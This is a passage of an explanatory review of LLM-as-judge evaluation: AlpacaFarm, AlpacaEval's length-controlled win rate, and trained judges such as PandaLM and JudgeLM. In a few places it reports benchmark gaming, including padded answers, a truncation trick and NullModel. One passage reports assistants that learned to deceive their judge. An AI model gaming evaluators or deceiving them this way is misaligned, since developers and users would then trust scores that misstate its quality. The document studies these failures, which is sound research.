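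Dubois and colleagues suspected that inconsistent verdicts produce a worse reward model, with more mistakes to exploit. To test this, they varied the pool of judges and the random reversals separately, using best-of-n. Adding reversals to the single GPT-4 prompt produced over-optimisation, while using the 13 judges without reversals did not, so the pool of judges mattered much less here than the reversals. They also tried several reversal rates and picked 25% because it was the lowest that produced the effect. The simulator's match with human data on this point is therefore partly the result of tuning, and doesn't show that it would predict over-optimisation in a new setting.

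Imitating human inconsistency also has a drawback. The table shows how human raters graded models trained on different sources of preferences when compared with the same baseline.

| Training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human preferences | 55% |
| PPO on one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model, no preferences | 44% |
| PPO on the 13 judges with reversals | 43% |

PPO training with the most faithful simulator produced a model no better than the starting model, even though the simulated judges had scored it ten points higher. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. The noisy simulator is better for choosing a training method, while a single consistent judge is better for producing a usable model without human labels.

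### How far the validation reaches

The test requests, including those from the demo, are simple and have only one turn. Every model that Dubois and colleagues trained started from LLaMA-7B, so the results may not hold for larger models. The simulator also needs judges much stronger than the model in training, which a laboratory working on the strongest model doesn't have. Even when the ranking of methods carries over to human feedback, the best settings may differ. The best value of β for PPO was 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones, so a developer would have to tune it again.

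The human judgments in the comparison came from very few people. The paper reports 16 raters in its description of the experiment but 13 in its limitations. The researchers chose the 16 from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers' own verdicts more than 70% of the time. The researchers later removed a rater who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That person may well have been careless, but removing people for disagreeing with GPT-4 raises the measured agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters.

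The choice of raters can also matter on a larger scale. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared three judges with two pools of human raters. When a judge matched one pool or the other, it matched the crowd workers 54% to 58% of the time. A judge's agreement with "humans" therefore depends partly on whom the researchers hired, although other measurement choices had larger effects.

### What later work found

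AlpacaFarm's method became a standard way to study over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used reversal rates of 25% and 35%, and found that combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation at both rates. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reused AlpacaFarm's data with 25% noise, and found that combining reward models failed if each had trained on the data only once.

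More recent results suggest that over-optimisation can occur without noise. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small judges to copy a stronger judge's scores, without any reversals, then used the small judges to train assistants for up to 1,200 steps. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, every assistant eventually got worse according to the stronger judge, even as its scores from the small judge approached the maximum. Using larger judges only delayed the decline. AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt may therefore have seemed to avoid over-optimisation partly because the training runs were too short. When the small judges did reason first, the stronger judge rated the resulting assistants highly, but the assistants had learned to deceive it.

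Reward model scores don't reveal corrupted preferences either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), best-of-n did no better than picking answers at random when half of the preferences were corrupted, but the reward model's scores still improved steadily.

The coin is a crude model of human error because it reverses a verdict between an excellent answer and a useless one as often as a verdict between two nearly equal answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) avoids this by scoring both answers with a reward model trained on real human feedback, then choosing between them at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The higher-scoring answer wins 55% of the time if the scores differ by 0.2, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. *DxHF* (2025) uses a similar rule with an adjustable setting for how consistently the simulated rater picks the better answer.

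People's inconsistency may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that it leaned in particular directions in two sets of human feedback. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. AlpacaFarm reverses preferences at random, which doesn't change the ranking of models. It can't simulate errors that lean one way, which can change the ranking.

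It is also unclear whether better models would simulate a group of people more accurately. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models of 8 to 671 billion parameters to predict how people would split on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. For chatbot answers, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only 0.23. On the examples that divided people most, models trained to reason came closer to the real split than ordinary versions in 18% of comparisons. Model judges can also be more uniform than people. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), different models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while people agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time.

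Training directly on judges' preferences, which AlpacaFarm treated as a side question, has had more success. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which people had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback, for summaries and helpful dialogue. But *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) attributes almost all of the gain from such training to the judge being a stronger model than the one that wrote the example answers. Training on example answers from GPT-4 worked better than existing methods that used AI feedback. This could not have shown up in AlpacaFarm, because every method in it starts from the same examples.

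Many developers still keep some human feedback as an anchor, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review. They may not need much. *RLTHF* (2025) found that models trained on AI labels, with human corrections on the 6–7% of cases where corrections mattered most, were better than models trained entirely on human labels. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the models, so we don't yet know whether people would agree.

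## How does AlpacaEval score models, and how does it correct for length?

AlpacaFarm's test was part of a simulator for researchers, but it could rank any chatbot. In May 2023 the same Stanford group turned it into AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that accepts results from anyone. It keeps AlpacaFarm's 805 requests and scores each model by its win rate.

### From simulator to leaderboard

AlpacaEval replaced the 13 judges and random reversals with a single GPT-4 prompt that asks for the two answers in order of preference, because human-like inconsistency only adds noise when the aim is to rank models. It also turned off the randomness in GPT-4's output. The software still shuffles the two answers, but it uses the same order for every model on a given request.

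AlpacaEval also let models write up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 300, and its maintainers regenerated Davinci003's baseline answers without the old limit. This probably made the baseline harder to beat. AlpacaFarm's PPO model, trained on human preferences, won 55% of human comparisons with the old baseline answers but scored 41.2% on AlpacaEval. The change of judge may explain part of the drop.

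The maintainers checked the new judge, GPT-4, against people on about 650 comparisons. It agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single person did (65.7%). Always picking the longer answer, regardless of content, would have matched the majority 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a single person did.

When two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, people chose the longer one 64% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time. The maintainers suspected that this was a weakness of their crowdworkers, who often put style above accuracy, rather than a general human preference. But because GPT-4 and the crowdworkers shared it, the first version of AlpacaEval did not correct its scores for length.

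### Version 2.0

GPT-4 soon had a win rate of 95.3% against Davinci003, which left little room for better models to score higher. In January 2024, AlpacaEval 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge. A score of 50% now meant matching GPT-4 Turbo, and the older GPT-4 dropped to 23.6%.

AlpacaEval 2.0 also began scoring each comparison by the judge's probabilities instead of its final choice. The judge names the better answer with a single token, and before producing it, assigns a probability to every possible token. If the token for the tested model's answer gets 70%, that model receives 0.7 of a win. Suppose two models each win six of ten comparisons. The first gets 0.9 for each win and 0.4 for each loss, and the second gets 0.6 for each win and 0.1 for each loss. A simple count gives both 60%, but their weighted win rates are 70% and 40%.

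Single-token replies made the judge faster and cheaper. A full run now takes under three minutes and costs less than $10. The short replies and the probabilities also reduced the judge's length bias, which surprised the maintainers.

### How one sentence could change a score

The remaining bias was easy to exploit. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) added one sentence to the prompts of several models, asking either for as much detail as possible or for the shortest answer that still contained everything necessary. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to be detailed. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, behind the open model Mixtral at 18.3%, but asking for detail raised its score to 24.4%.

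People may like longer answers too, but they would probably notice if a developer padded every answer to climb a leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues concluded that developers could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would not work on people.

### The length-controlled win rate

The correction, which became AlpacaEval's default in March 2024, is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. It needs no new answers or verdicts. A model's answers are longer than the baseline's on some requests and shorter on others, and the verdicts on the two kinds give an idea of how much the judge favours length. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the verdicts, in which the probability that model m beats baseline b on request x is

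P(m beats b on x) = logistic( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in quality between the two models.

The second term is the effect of length. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ sets how strongly length affects the verdict. The term uses the tanh function, which levels off towards 1 or −1, because the first extra paragraph should matter more than the tenth.

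The third term allows for requests that suit one model better than the other. γ_x is the difficulty of request x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b sets how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison. If the baseline is unusually good at code, for example, this term accounts for some of the variation that would otherwise make the other estimates less precise.

The choice of model affects the verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. Equal lengths make Δ zero, and since tanh(0) = 0, the whole length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains over all requests:

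LC = 100 × average over x of logistic( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8, the instruction term is 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The terms sum to 0.21, giving a raw win probability of about 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the probability is about 40%, so the model looked slightly better than the baseline only because its answer was longer. If its answer had been one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the raw probability would have been about 27%, but the length-controlled probability would still be about 40%.

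Dubois and colleagues chose this formula partly because its result still behaves like a win rate. When the baseline is compared with itself, all three terms are zero, and logistic(0) is 50%. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, including the length term, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Since logistic(−t) = 1 − logistic(t), if a model scores 40% against the baseline, the baseline scores 60% against the model. Dividing a win rate by length would generally lose both properties. The fitted regression can also predict the result between any two models on the leaderboard, so a reader can change the baseline without running the judge again.

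### Fitting the regression and preventing abuse

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each request from all the models together, then hold those values fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores. With 128 models, the regression has 1,189 parameters, estimated from about 103,000 verdicts.

Correcting for length lets developers cheat in a different way. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and keep in full only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model would then win only with its full-length answers, so the regression would fit a very large φ and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%.

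They therefore added a penalty for large values of φ, so that the model term accounts for poor results first and the length term explains only what remains. The penalty barely changed the scores of ordinary models and reduced the gamed model's score to 12.2%, still more than three times its raw rate.

### What the correction changed

The table shows the win rates of the six models that Dubois and colleagues tested with both prompts.

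| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

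On average, the spread across prompts fell from 25% of a model's score to 10%, but the improvement varied by model. GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost vanished. The older GPT-4's range fell only from 14 points to 12, and GPT-3.5's range in points grew slightly. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

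The correction helped models that write short answers move up the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A version of Mistral that Snorkel had trained on preferences, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained on preferences, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

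The ranking also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's, with the Spearman correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98 on the 38 models that appeared in both. The typical difference between a model's two ranks therefore fell from nearly four places to about two. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave p = 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive. Arena voters may also favour long answers, so agreement with them can't prove that the length bias has gone.

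Dubois and colleagues compared the regression with two simpler corrections. The first averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers, weighting the two groups equally. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, but the truncation trick raised a model's score by 40.8 points. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96, and the trick raised the score by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression. The regression matched the Arena best, and its scores varied least with the prompt. It can also correct for other features, such as lists, if they are added as terms. Chatbot Arena's style control works similarly.

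### When length carries information

The correction removes everything that correlates with length, which may include real content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges don't favour length itself. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information, which usually grows with length.

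In one set of experiments, GPT-4 Turbo answered the AlpacaEval requests under various instructions, and the judge compared these answers with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones. Length alone did not determine the judge's preferences. Repeating each answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell to 13.0%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details won 9.3% of comparisons. When the instruction asked for thorough coverage, the average length rose from 373 words to 488, and the win rate was 66.3%.

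Their measure of information is less convincing because it doesn't distinguish useful information from irrelevant information. It is a type of entropy calculated from numerical representations of the request and the answer, and it gave the answers full of unrelated details scores as high as the ordinary ones.

The comparison with people is a more serious challenge. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 technology professionals and researchers, and five of them judged each answer. The third row of the table is for a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

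| GPT-4 Turbo's instructions | Human win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate at matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The raw win rate is within about five points of the human win rate in every row, while the length-controlled rate is up to 24 points away. People preferred the answers in the last row two to one, but after length control those answers appear no better than the baseline's. Results for Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B followed a similar pattern.

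Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, changes the baseline answer instead of correcting the score. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five reference answers to each request, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000, and the judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. With lengths matched this way, the judge's win rates were within about a percentage point of human raters'. In one example, a model used nearly 600 words to answer whether a tweet was offensive. The judge preferred this answer to a much shorter baseline and the human raters did not, but the judge and the raters agreed once the reference was equally long.

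AdapAlpaca has weaknesses too. Forcing an answer into a word limit can make the answer worse. GPT-4 is also both the baseline and the judge, as Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper.

The ordinary human win rate is arguably the wrong standard for judging length control. People saw those answers at their real lengths, so their votes include any benefit from the extra detail, which the correction removes on purpose. The last column of the table is a fairer test, though an inexact one, because AdapAlpaca changes the length of the baseline's answer, while the regression estimates the effect of changing the length of the model's. Against that column, the errors shrink from 24, 7 and 17 points to about 6, 2 and 10. The 10-point error still matters, because people preferred those answers even at equal length.

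A defender of length control can also argue that a leaderboard is meant to help people choose a model. If any model will give more detail when asked, a higher score for detail is little help in making that choice. Length control is better for comparing models this way, but it is less suitable for deciding which of two actual answers a user would prefer.

The length correction also becomes unreliable when nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, because the length term then hardly varies and the regression has little data for separating length from quality. This may explain an odd result for AdapAlpaca's own reference answers. The length-controlled win rate was 54.3% for those averaging 708 words and 36.2% for those averaging 913 words, although the raw win rate fell only from 71.2% to 67.0%.

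Developers have met the same problem in training. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences scored unexpectedly low on AlpacaEval, and suggests that the length correction penalised its answers for being about 200 characters longer than a rival model's. Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier length corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring people's legitimate preferences about length.

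Comparing a model's AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca win rates can help show how much of a gain comes from longer answers. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2 70B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO lengthened its answers from 184 to 267 words and raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. On AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of matched length, the gain was 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained.

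### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

Klu, a software company, reports in its guide *What is AlpacaEval?* that as of October 2026 the AlpacaEval leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, so it has no models from 2025 or 2026. The top entry is NullModel, which was built to show that the benchmark can be gamed and has a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

The genuine entries also raise doubts. A version of Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B with extra preference training scores 76.7%, while GPT-4o had 57.5% in a July 2024 snapshot. The small model was probably not that much better in general. More likely, the extra training made its answers similar to those this judge tends to pick for simple requests, which average only 165 characters according to the evaluation toolkit EvalScope.

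Researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare training methods. *SP^2DPO* reports both raw and length-controlled win rates under the official procedure. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, replaces GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 as the judge to improve reliability and cut costs by about 90%. According to Klu, AlpacaEval added its own GPT-4.1 option in August 2025. As with MT-Bench, scores from different judges are not comparable.

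EvalScope doesn't support length control, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, also ranks models by raw win rate. It notes that length control adjusts the overall score without changing any individual verdict. To check whether length explained its results, it repeated some comparisons using only answers within 25% of the baseline's length, and the outcome differed from claim to claim. An AlpacaEval score is hard to interpret unless its source names the judge and says whether the win rate is raw or length-controlled. Length control alone raises Claude 3 Opus's win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%.

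## What does PandaLM show about small judges trained for the task?

AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval rely on OpenAI's models as judges. A developer who uses them pays for every run, sends data to another company, and cannot control changes to the judge. These problems are worse when choosing training settings, which can mean comparing dozens of versions of one model. Many developers in 2023 skipped that comparison and copied the settings Stanford had used for Alpaca. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) offered an open alternative, a judge with 7 billion parameters that runs on the developer's own machines.

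### Teaching a small model to judge

The requests in PandaLM's training data came from Alpaca's training set. Five open models of about 7 billion parameters (LLaMA, Bloom, Cerebras-GPT, OPT and Pythia) answered them, each after fine-tuning on Alpaca's data with Alpaca's settings. GPT-3.5 then compared the answers in pairs. For each pair, it wrote a verdict (first answer, second answer or tie), a short reason and its own reference answer. In one case, the request was for an example of qualitative data, and the two answers were customer feedback and a customer review. GPT-3.5 called this a tie because both were correct and similar, and gave an interview transcript as its reference answer.

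Wang and colleagues discarded malformed outputs and every pair on which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which left 300,000 examples. This filter removes verdicts that depended on position, but it probably also removes many close calls, and it doesn't remove mistakes that GPT-3.5 makes in both orders.

LLaMA-7B then learned to reproduce the verdict, the reason and the reference, in that order. When Wang and colleagues trained a version on the verdicts alone, its accuracy against human labels fell from 59.3% to 47.2%, the same as always giving the most common label. PandaLM writes its verdict before its reason, so the reason can't influence the verdict, and the benefit must come from what the model learns in training. Years later, Liu and colleagues found something similar with judges that reason before their verdict: the small judges worked well only if their training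 included the stronger judge's reasoning.

Small models of the time could hardly judge without such training. The original LLaMA-7B scored 12%, close to what it would get by always answering "tie". A version with 30 billion parameters and five worked examples in its prompt reached 42%.

### A test set of clear cases

To test the judge, Wang and colleagues collected about 2,500 pairs of answers from the same five models, this time to requests that people had written. Three trained annotators from an outside company labelled each pair independently. The researchers removed the pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed, which left 999. The annotators preferred the first answer in 422 of these and the second in 472, and called 105 a tie.

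The cut removed about three-fifths of the data. Wang and colleagues justify it by saying that the discarded pairs needed knowledge that was hard to obtain. That is probably true of some, but people also disagree when two answers are about equally good or when their tastes differ, and a judge in real use has to handle those cases too. The test therefore measures how well a judge handles clear cases, and the same judge would probably score lower on all 2,500 pairs.

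The annotators' kappa of 0.85 to 0.88 is also high largely because PandaLM removed the pairs that divided them. It doesn't show that they were more reliable than the annotators in the MT-Bench or AlpacaFarm studies, which kept such pairs.

### What "88% of GPT-4" means

The table compares the judges' verdicts with the human labels. Ties count as a third verdict. As in the MT-Bench study, a verdict that changed when the two answers were swapped became a tie.

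| Judge | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 0.618 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 0.582 |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% | 0.546 |
| Always the second answer | 47.2% | 0.214 |

Wang and colleagues at first credited PandaLM-7B with 88.28% of GPT-4's evaluation ability. This is the ratio of the two F1 scores, 0.5456 / 0.6180. To calculate F1 for one kind of verdict, say a tie, one needs its precision (the share of the judge's ties that people also called ties) and its recall (the share of people's ties that the judge found). Then

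F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the table gives the average over the three kinds of verdict. The trouble with the ratio is that a useless judge doesn't score zero. One that always picked the second answer would have 35% of GPT-4's "ability" by this measure. A fairer comparison is how far each judge's accuracy rises above that of the useless one. PandaLM-7B is 12 points above it and GPT-4 is 19, so PandaLM has about 62% of GPT-4's advantage. The abstract of the conference version of *PandaLM* drops the percentage and calls the two "comparable", which is generous.

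Ties explain much of the low accuracy. People called 105 pairs a tie, but GPT-4 called 330 a tie and PandaLM-7B 297. At least 225 of GPT-4's 335 errors therefore came from calling a tie where people had a preference. When GPT-4 picked a winner, it agreed with people at least 84% of the time, while PandaLM-7B agreed between 69% and 84% of the time. The published counts don't allow a narrower range.

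A larger version, PandaLM-70B, reached 66.9% accuracy and an F1 of 0.692, which Wang and colleagues describe as surpassing GPT-4. Its accuracy lead is four pairs out of 999. Its F1 lead is much larger, but the two scores almost certainly use different averages. PandaLM-70B's recall equals its accuracy to four decimal places, which always happens when each verdict is weighted by how often it occurs. GPT-4's recall differs from its accuracy, so it must have been averaged another way. It is safe to conclude that an open model of 70 billion parameters had caught up with the GPT-4 of 2023 on this test.

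PandaLM's test set has stayed in use longer than its judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.753 for the best judge it tested on these pairs and 0.920 for a human annotator compared with the others. The human figure is high partly because the test set leaves out pairs with low annotator agreement, but newer judges still disagree with people on cases that people find clear.

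### Choosing training settings

A judge with 59% accuracy may still be good enough to choose between models, because the choice depends on many verdicts. Suppose people would prefer model A's answer on 100 of 170 requests and model B's on the other 70, and a judge gets each comparison right 70% of the time. The judge would give A 91 wins on average, and A would come out ahead in roughly four out of five such tests. This works only if the errors are random. If the judge always picks the longer answer, for example, adding more requests won't help.

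Wang and colleagues tested PandaLM-7B on this task. They trained each of the five models with 80 combinations of settings, varying the learning rate, how it fell over time, the optimiser and the number of passes through the data. PandaLM compared the versions' answers to 170 requests, first to pick the best version in each of four groups of 20, then to pick the best of those four. People then compared the winner with a version trained on Alpaca's settings.

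When people compared the outputs, the version that PandaLM chose won 79.8 comparisons on average, lost 25.2 and tied 65. Both people and GPT-4 preferred it for all five base models, though GPT-4 did so by a smaller margin (47.0 wins to 26.2 losses). This is the best evidence for PandaLM, because it tests the judge on the task it was built for and uses human preferences to evaluate the results.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge, though, because it compares settings found by searching 80 combinations with Alpaca's defaults. A search guided by GPT-3.5, or by a simple automatic measure, might have done as well. The search and the final comparison also appear to have used the same 170 requests, which gives the chosen version a slight advantage.

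The better settings also did little to improve the models' knowledge. On four multiple-choice tests, LLaMA's average rose by 1.5 points and Pythia's by 1.0, OPT's hardly changed, and Bloom's and Cerebras-GPT's fell slightly. Yet people preferred Cerebras-GPT with the better settings by 88 to 25. As with the LLaMA models trained for MT-Bench, most of the improvement seems to be in how the answers read.

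### JudgeLM and Auto-J

The next trained judges used GPT-4 as the teacher. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, paid about $4,000 for GPT-4's scores and reasons on 100,000 pairs of answers from 11 models, and trained judges of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They also moved the treatment of bias from the prompt into the training data:

- Swap augmentation adds a copy of each example with the answers reversed. In a small trial, the share of verdicts that survived a swap rose from 73% to 79%.
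- Reference support adds reference answers to the training prompts, for questions where the judge lacks the knowledge.
- Reference drop leaves the reference out of some examples at random. Without it, the judge became dependent on the format. One trained without references agreed with GPT-4 76% of the time, but only 73% when its prompt included a reference, although the extra information should have helped.

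JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, so it can leave the reasons out. The 7-billion-parameter version judges 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight data-centre GPUs.

Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, counting ties. They present this as higher than the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, but that figure comes from different questions and leaves out ties. On PandaLM's human labels, the three sizes of JudgeLM scored 65.1%, 69.0% and 75.2%, without having trained on PandaLM's data. The largest beat the 66.5% that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-4, its teacher. A later GPT-4 scored 75.8% on the same test, so the largest JudgeLM is better described as equal to GPT-4 than superior to it.

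*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge trained on far fewer but more varied examples. The researchers divided requests into 58 types, such as planning or writing an email, and gave GPT-4 separate criteria for each. They kept a pairwise verdict only if it matched an existing human label, which left 3,436 pairs. They also added 960 single answers with grades and critiques, so Auto-J can both compare two answers and grade one on its own.

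The criteria don't appear in Auto-J's own prompts. When Li and colleagues included them, the model tended to paraphrase them instead of judging, so they relied on it to learn the criteria from GPT-4's critiques. On 1,392 new pairs covering all 58 types, with ties counted, Auto-J agreed with people 54.8% of the time and GPT-4 61.9%. PandaLM agreed 38.9% of the time, hardly better than always giving the most common label (37.4%).

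### Outside the training data

That collapse suggests that PandaLM had learned to judge only one kind of request and answer. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) checked this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* by trying the judges on one another's test sets. The figures below count ties as a third verdict.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test |
|---|---|---|---|
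| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% |

PandaLM-7B scores almost ten points more here on its own test than Wang and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that they counted every inconsistent verdict as a tie, which lowers the score a lot when people rarely chose ties. The labels in JudgeLM's test come from GPT-4, so GPT-4's score in that column partly measures agreement with itself.

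Auto-J, which had the most varied training, generalizes best and beats PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Performance fell more when the task changed than when the data changed. Prometheus, which was trained only to grade single answers, got 25% on JudgeLM's pairs. It got 54% when it graded each answer separately and Huang and colleagues compared the grades. On MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, all four trained judges scored between 49% and 55%, compared with 67% for GPT-4. On pairs designed so that the worse answer looks better, PandaLM picked the right one between 17% and 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

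The judges had also largely stopped following instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept answering in their usual format. The researchers conclude that this kind of training turns a language model into a classifier for one task. To support this, they trained DeBERTa on the same data. DeBERTa is a language model about a twentieth of the size, and it can't write text. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test and 72.3% on PandaLM's, as good as the judges that write explanations. It scored only 31.7% on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of those answers were too long for it to read.

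Narrow judges can still save money if another judge handles the unfamiliar cases. Huang and colleagues used JudgeLM for the half of the comparisons on which it was most confident and sent the rest to GPT-4. Average accuracy over four test sets was 77.5%, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone.

A trained judge also becomes less reliable as the models it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models, each with three methods, to tell right from wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. The training answers came from older, weaker models, and all nine judges did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on the newer answers helped every time, by up to 7.6 points, and reduced accuracy on the old answers only a little. Nearly all the judges also did worse on problems they had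 not seen in training. PandaLM was trained on answers from five models that were weak even in 2023, so it was unlikely to stay reliable on answers from newer models.

Training a model as a judge doesn't have to reduce its general ability. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained as a judge in two stages did about as well on general tests as the standard chat version of the same model. But when *JudgePanel* (2026) compared specialised judges with general models on four judge test sets, the specialised judges were not consistently better, even at 70 billion parameters, and most had position bias.

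Developers who want privacy may no longer need a specialised judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that several general open models of 32 billion parameters or more, and one of 14 billion, agreed well with people on basic tests of quality and security. These models run locally, as PandaLM does, and can follow new instructions. The paper also advises against using specialised judges outside their speciality.

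### Judges that reason

Since 2025, many new judges have learned by reinforcement learning instead of copying a teacher. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and the training rewards it when the verdict is right. This training needs only pairs with a known better answer, not a teacher's explanations. *J1* (2025) trains judges this way. One of its prompts has the judge work out what a good answer would need, and write a reference answer if that would help, before comparing the two given answers.

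Reinforcement learning seems to help judges with unfamiliar tasks. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges of images to answer yes or no about one image at a time, then asked them to choose between two. The judge trained by imitation did badly, much as Prometheus had with pairs of texts, but the one trained by reinforcement learning handled the new task. This is only one comparison, and it used images, but it suggests that PandaLM's training method was part of its problem.

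The gains on hard questions are large. JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists scores of 13% for PandaLM, 25% to 36% for the three JudgeLMs, 37% for Auto-J and 51% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Scores can fall below 50% because tests like this often count a verdict only if it is right with the answers shown in either order, as *J4R* (2025), which introduces another small reasoning judge, does for all its comparisons. The new judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* has 8 billion parameters, about as many as PandaLM, and scores 73%, slightly more than OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Without reasoning, it scores 65%. Reasoning adds 19 points on logic questions and 13 on code but nothing on knowledge questions, where a small model can't work out a fact it never learned.

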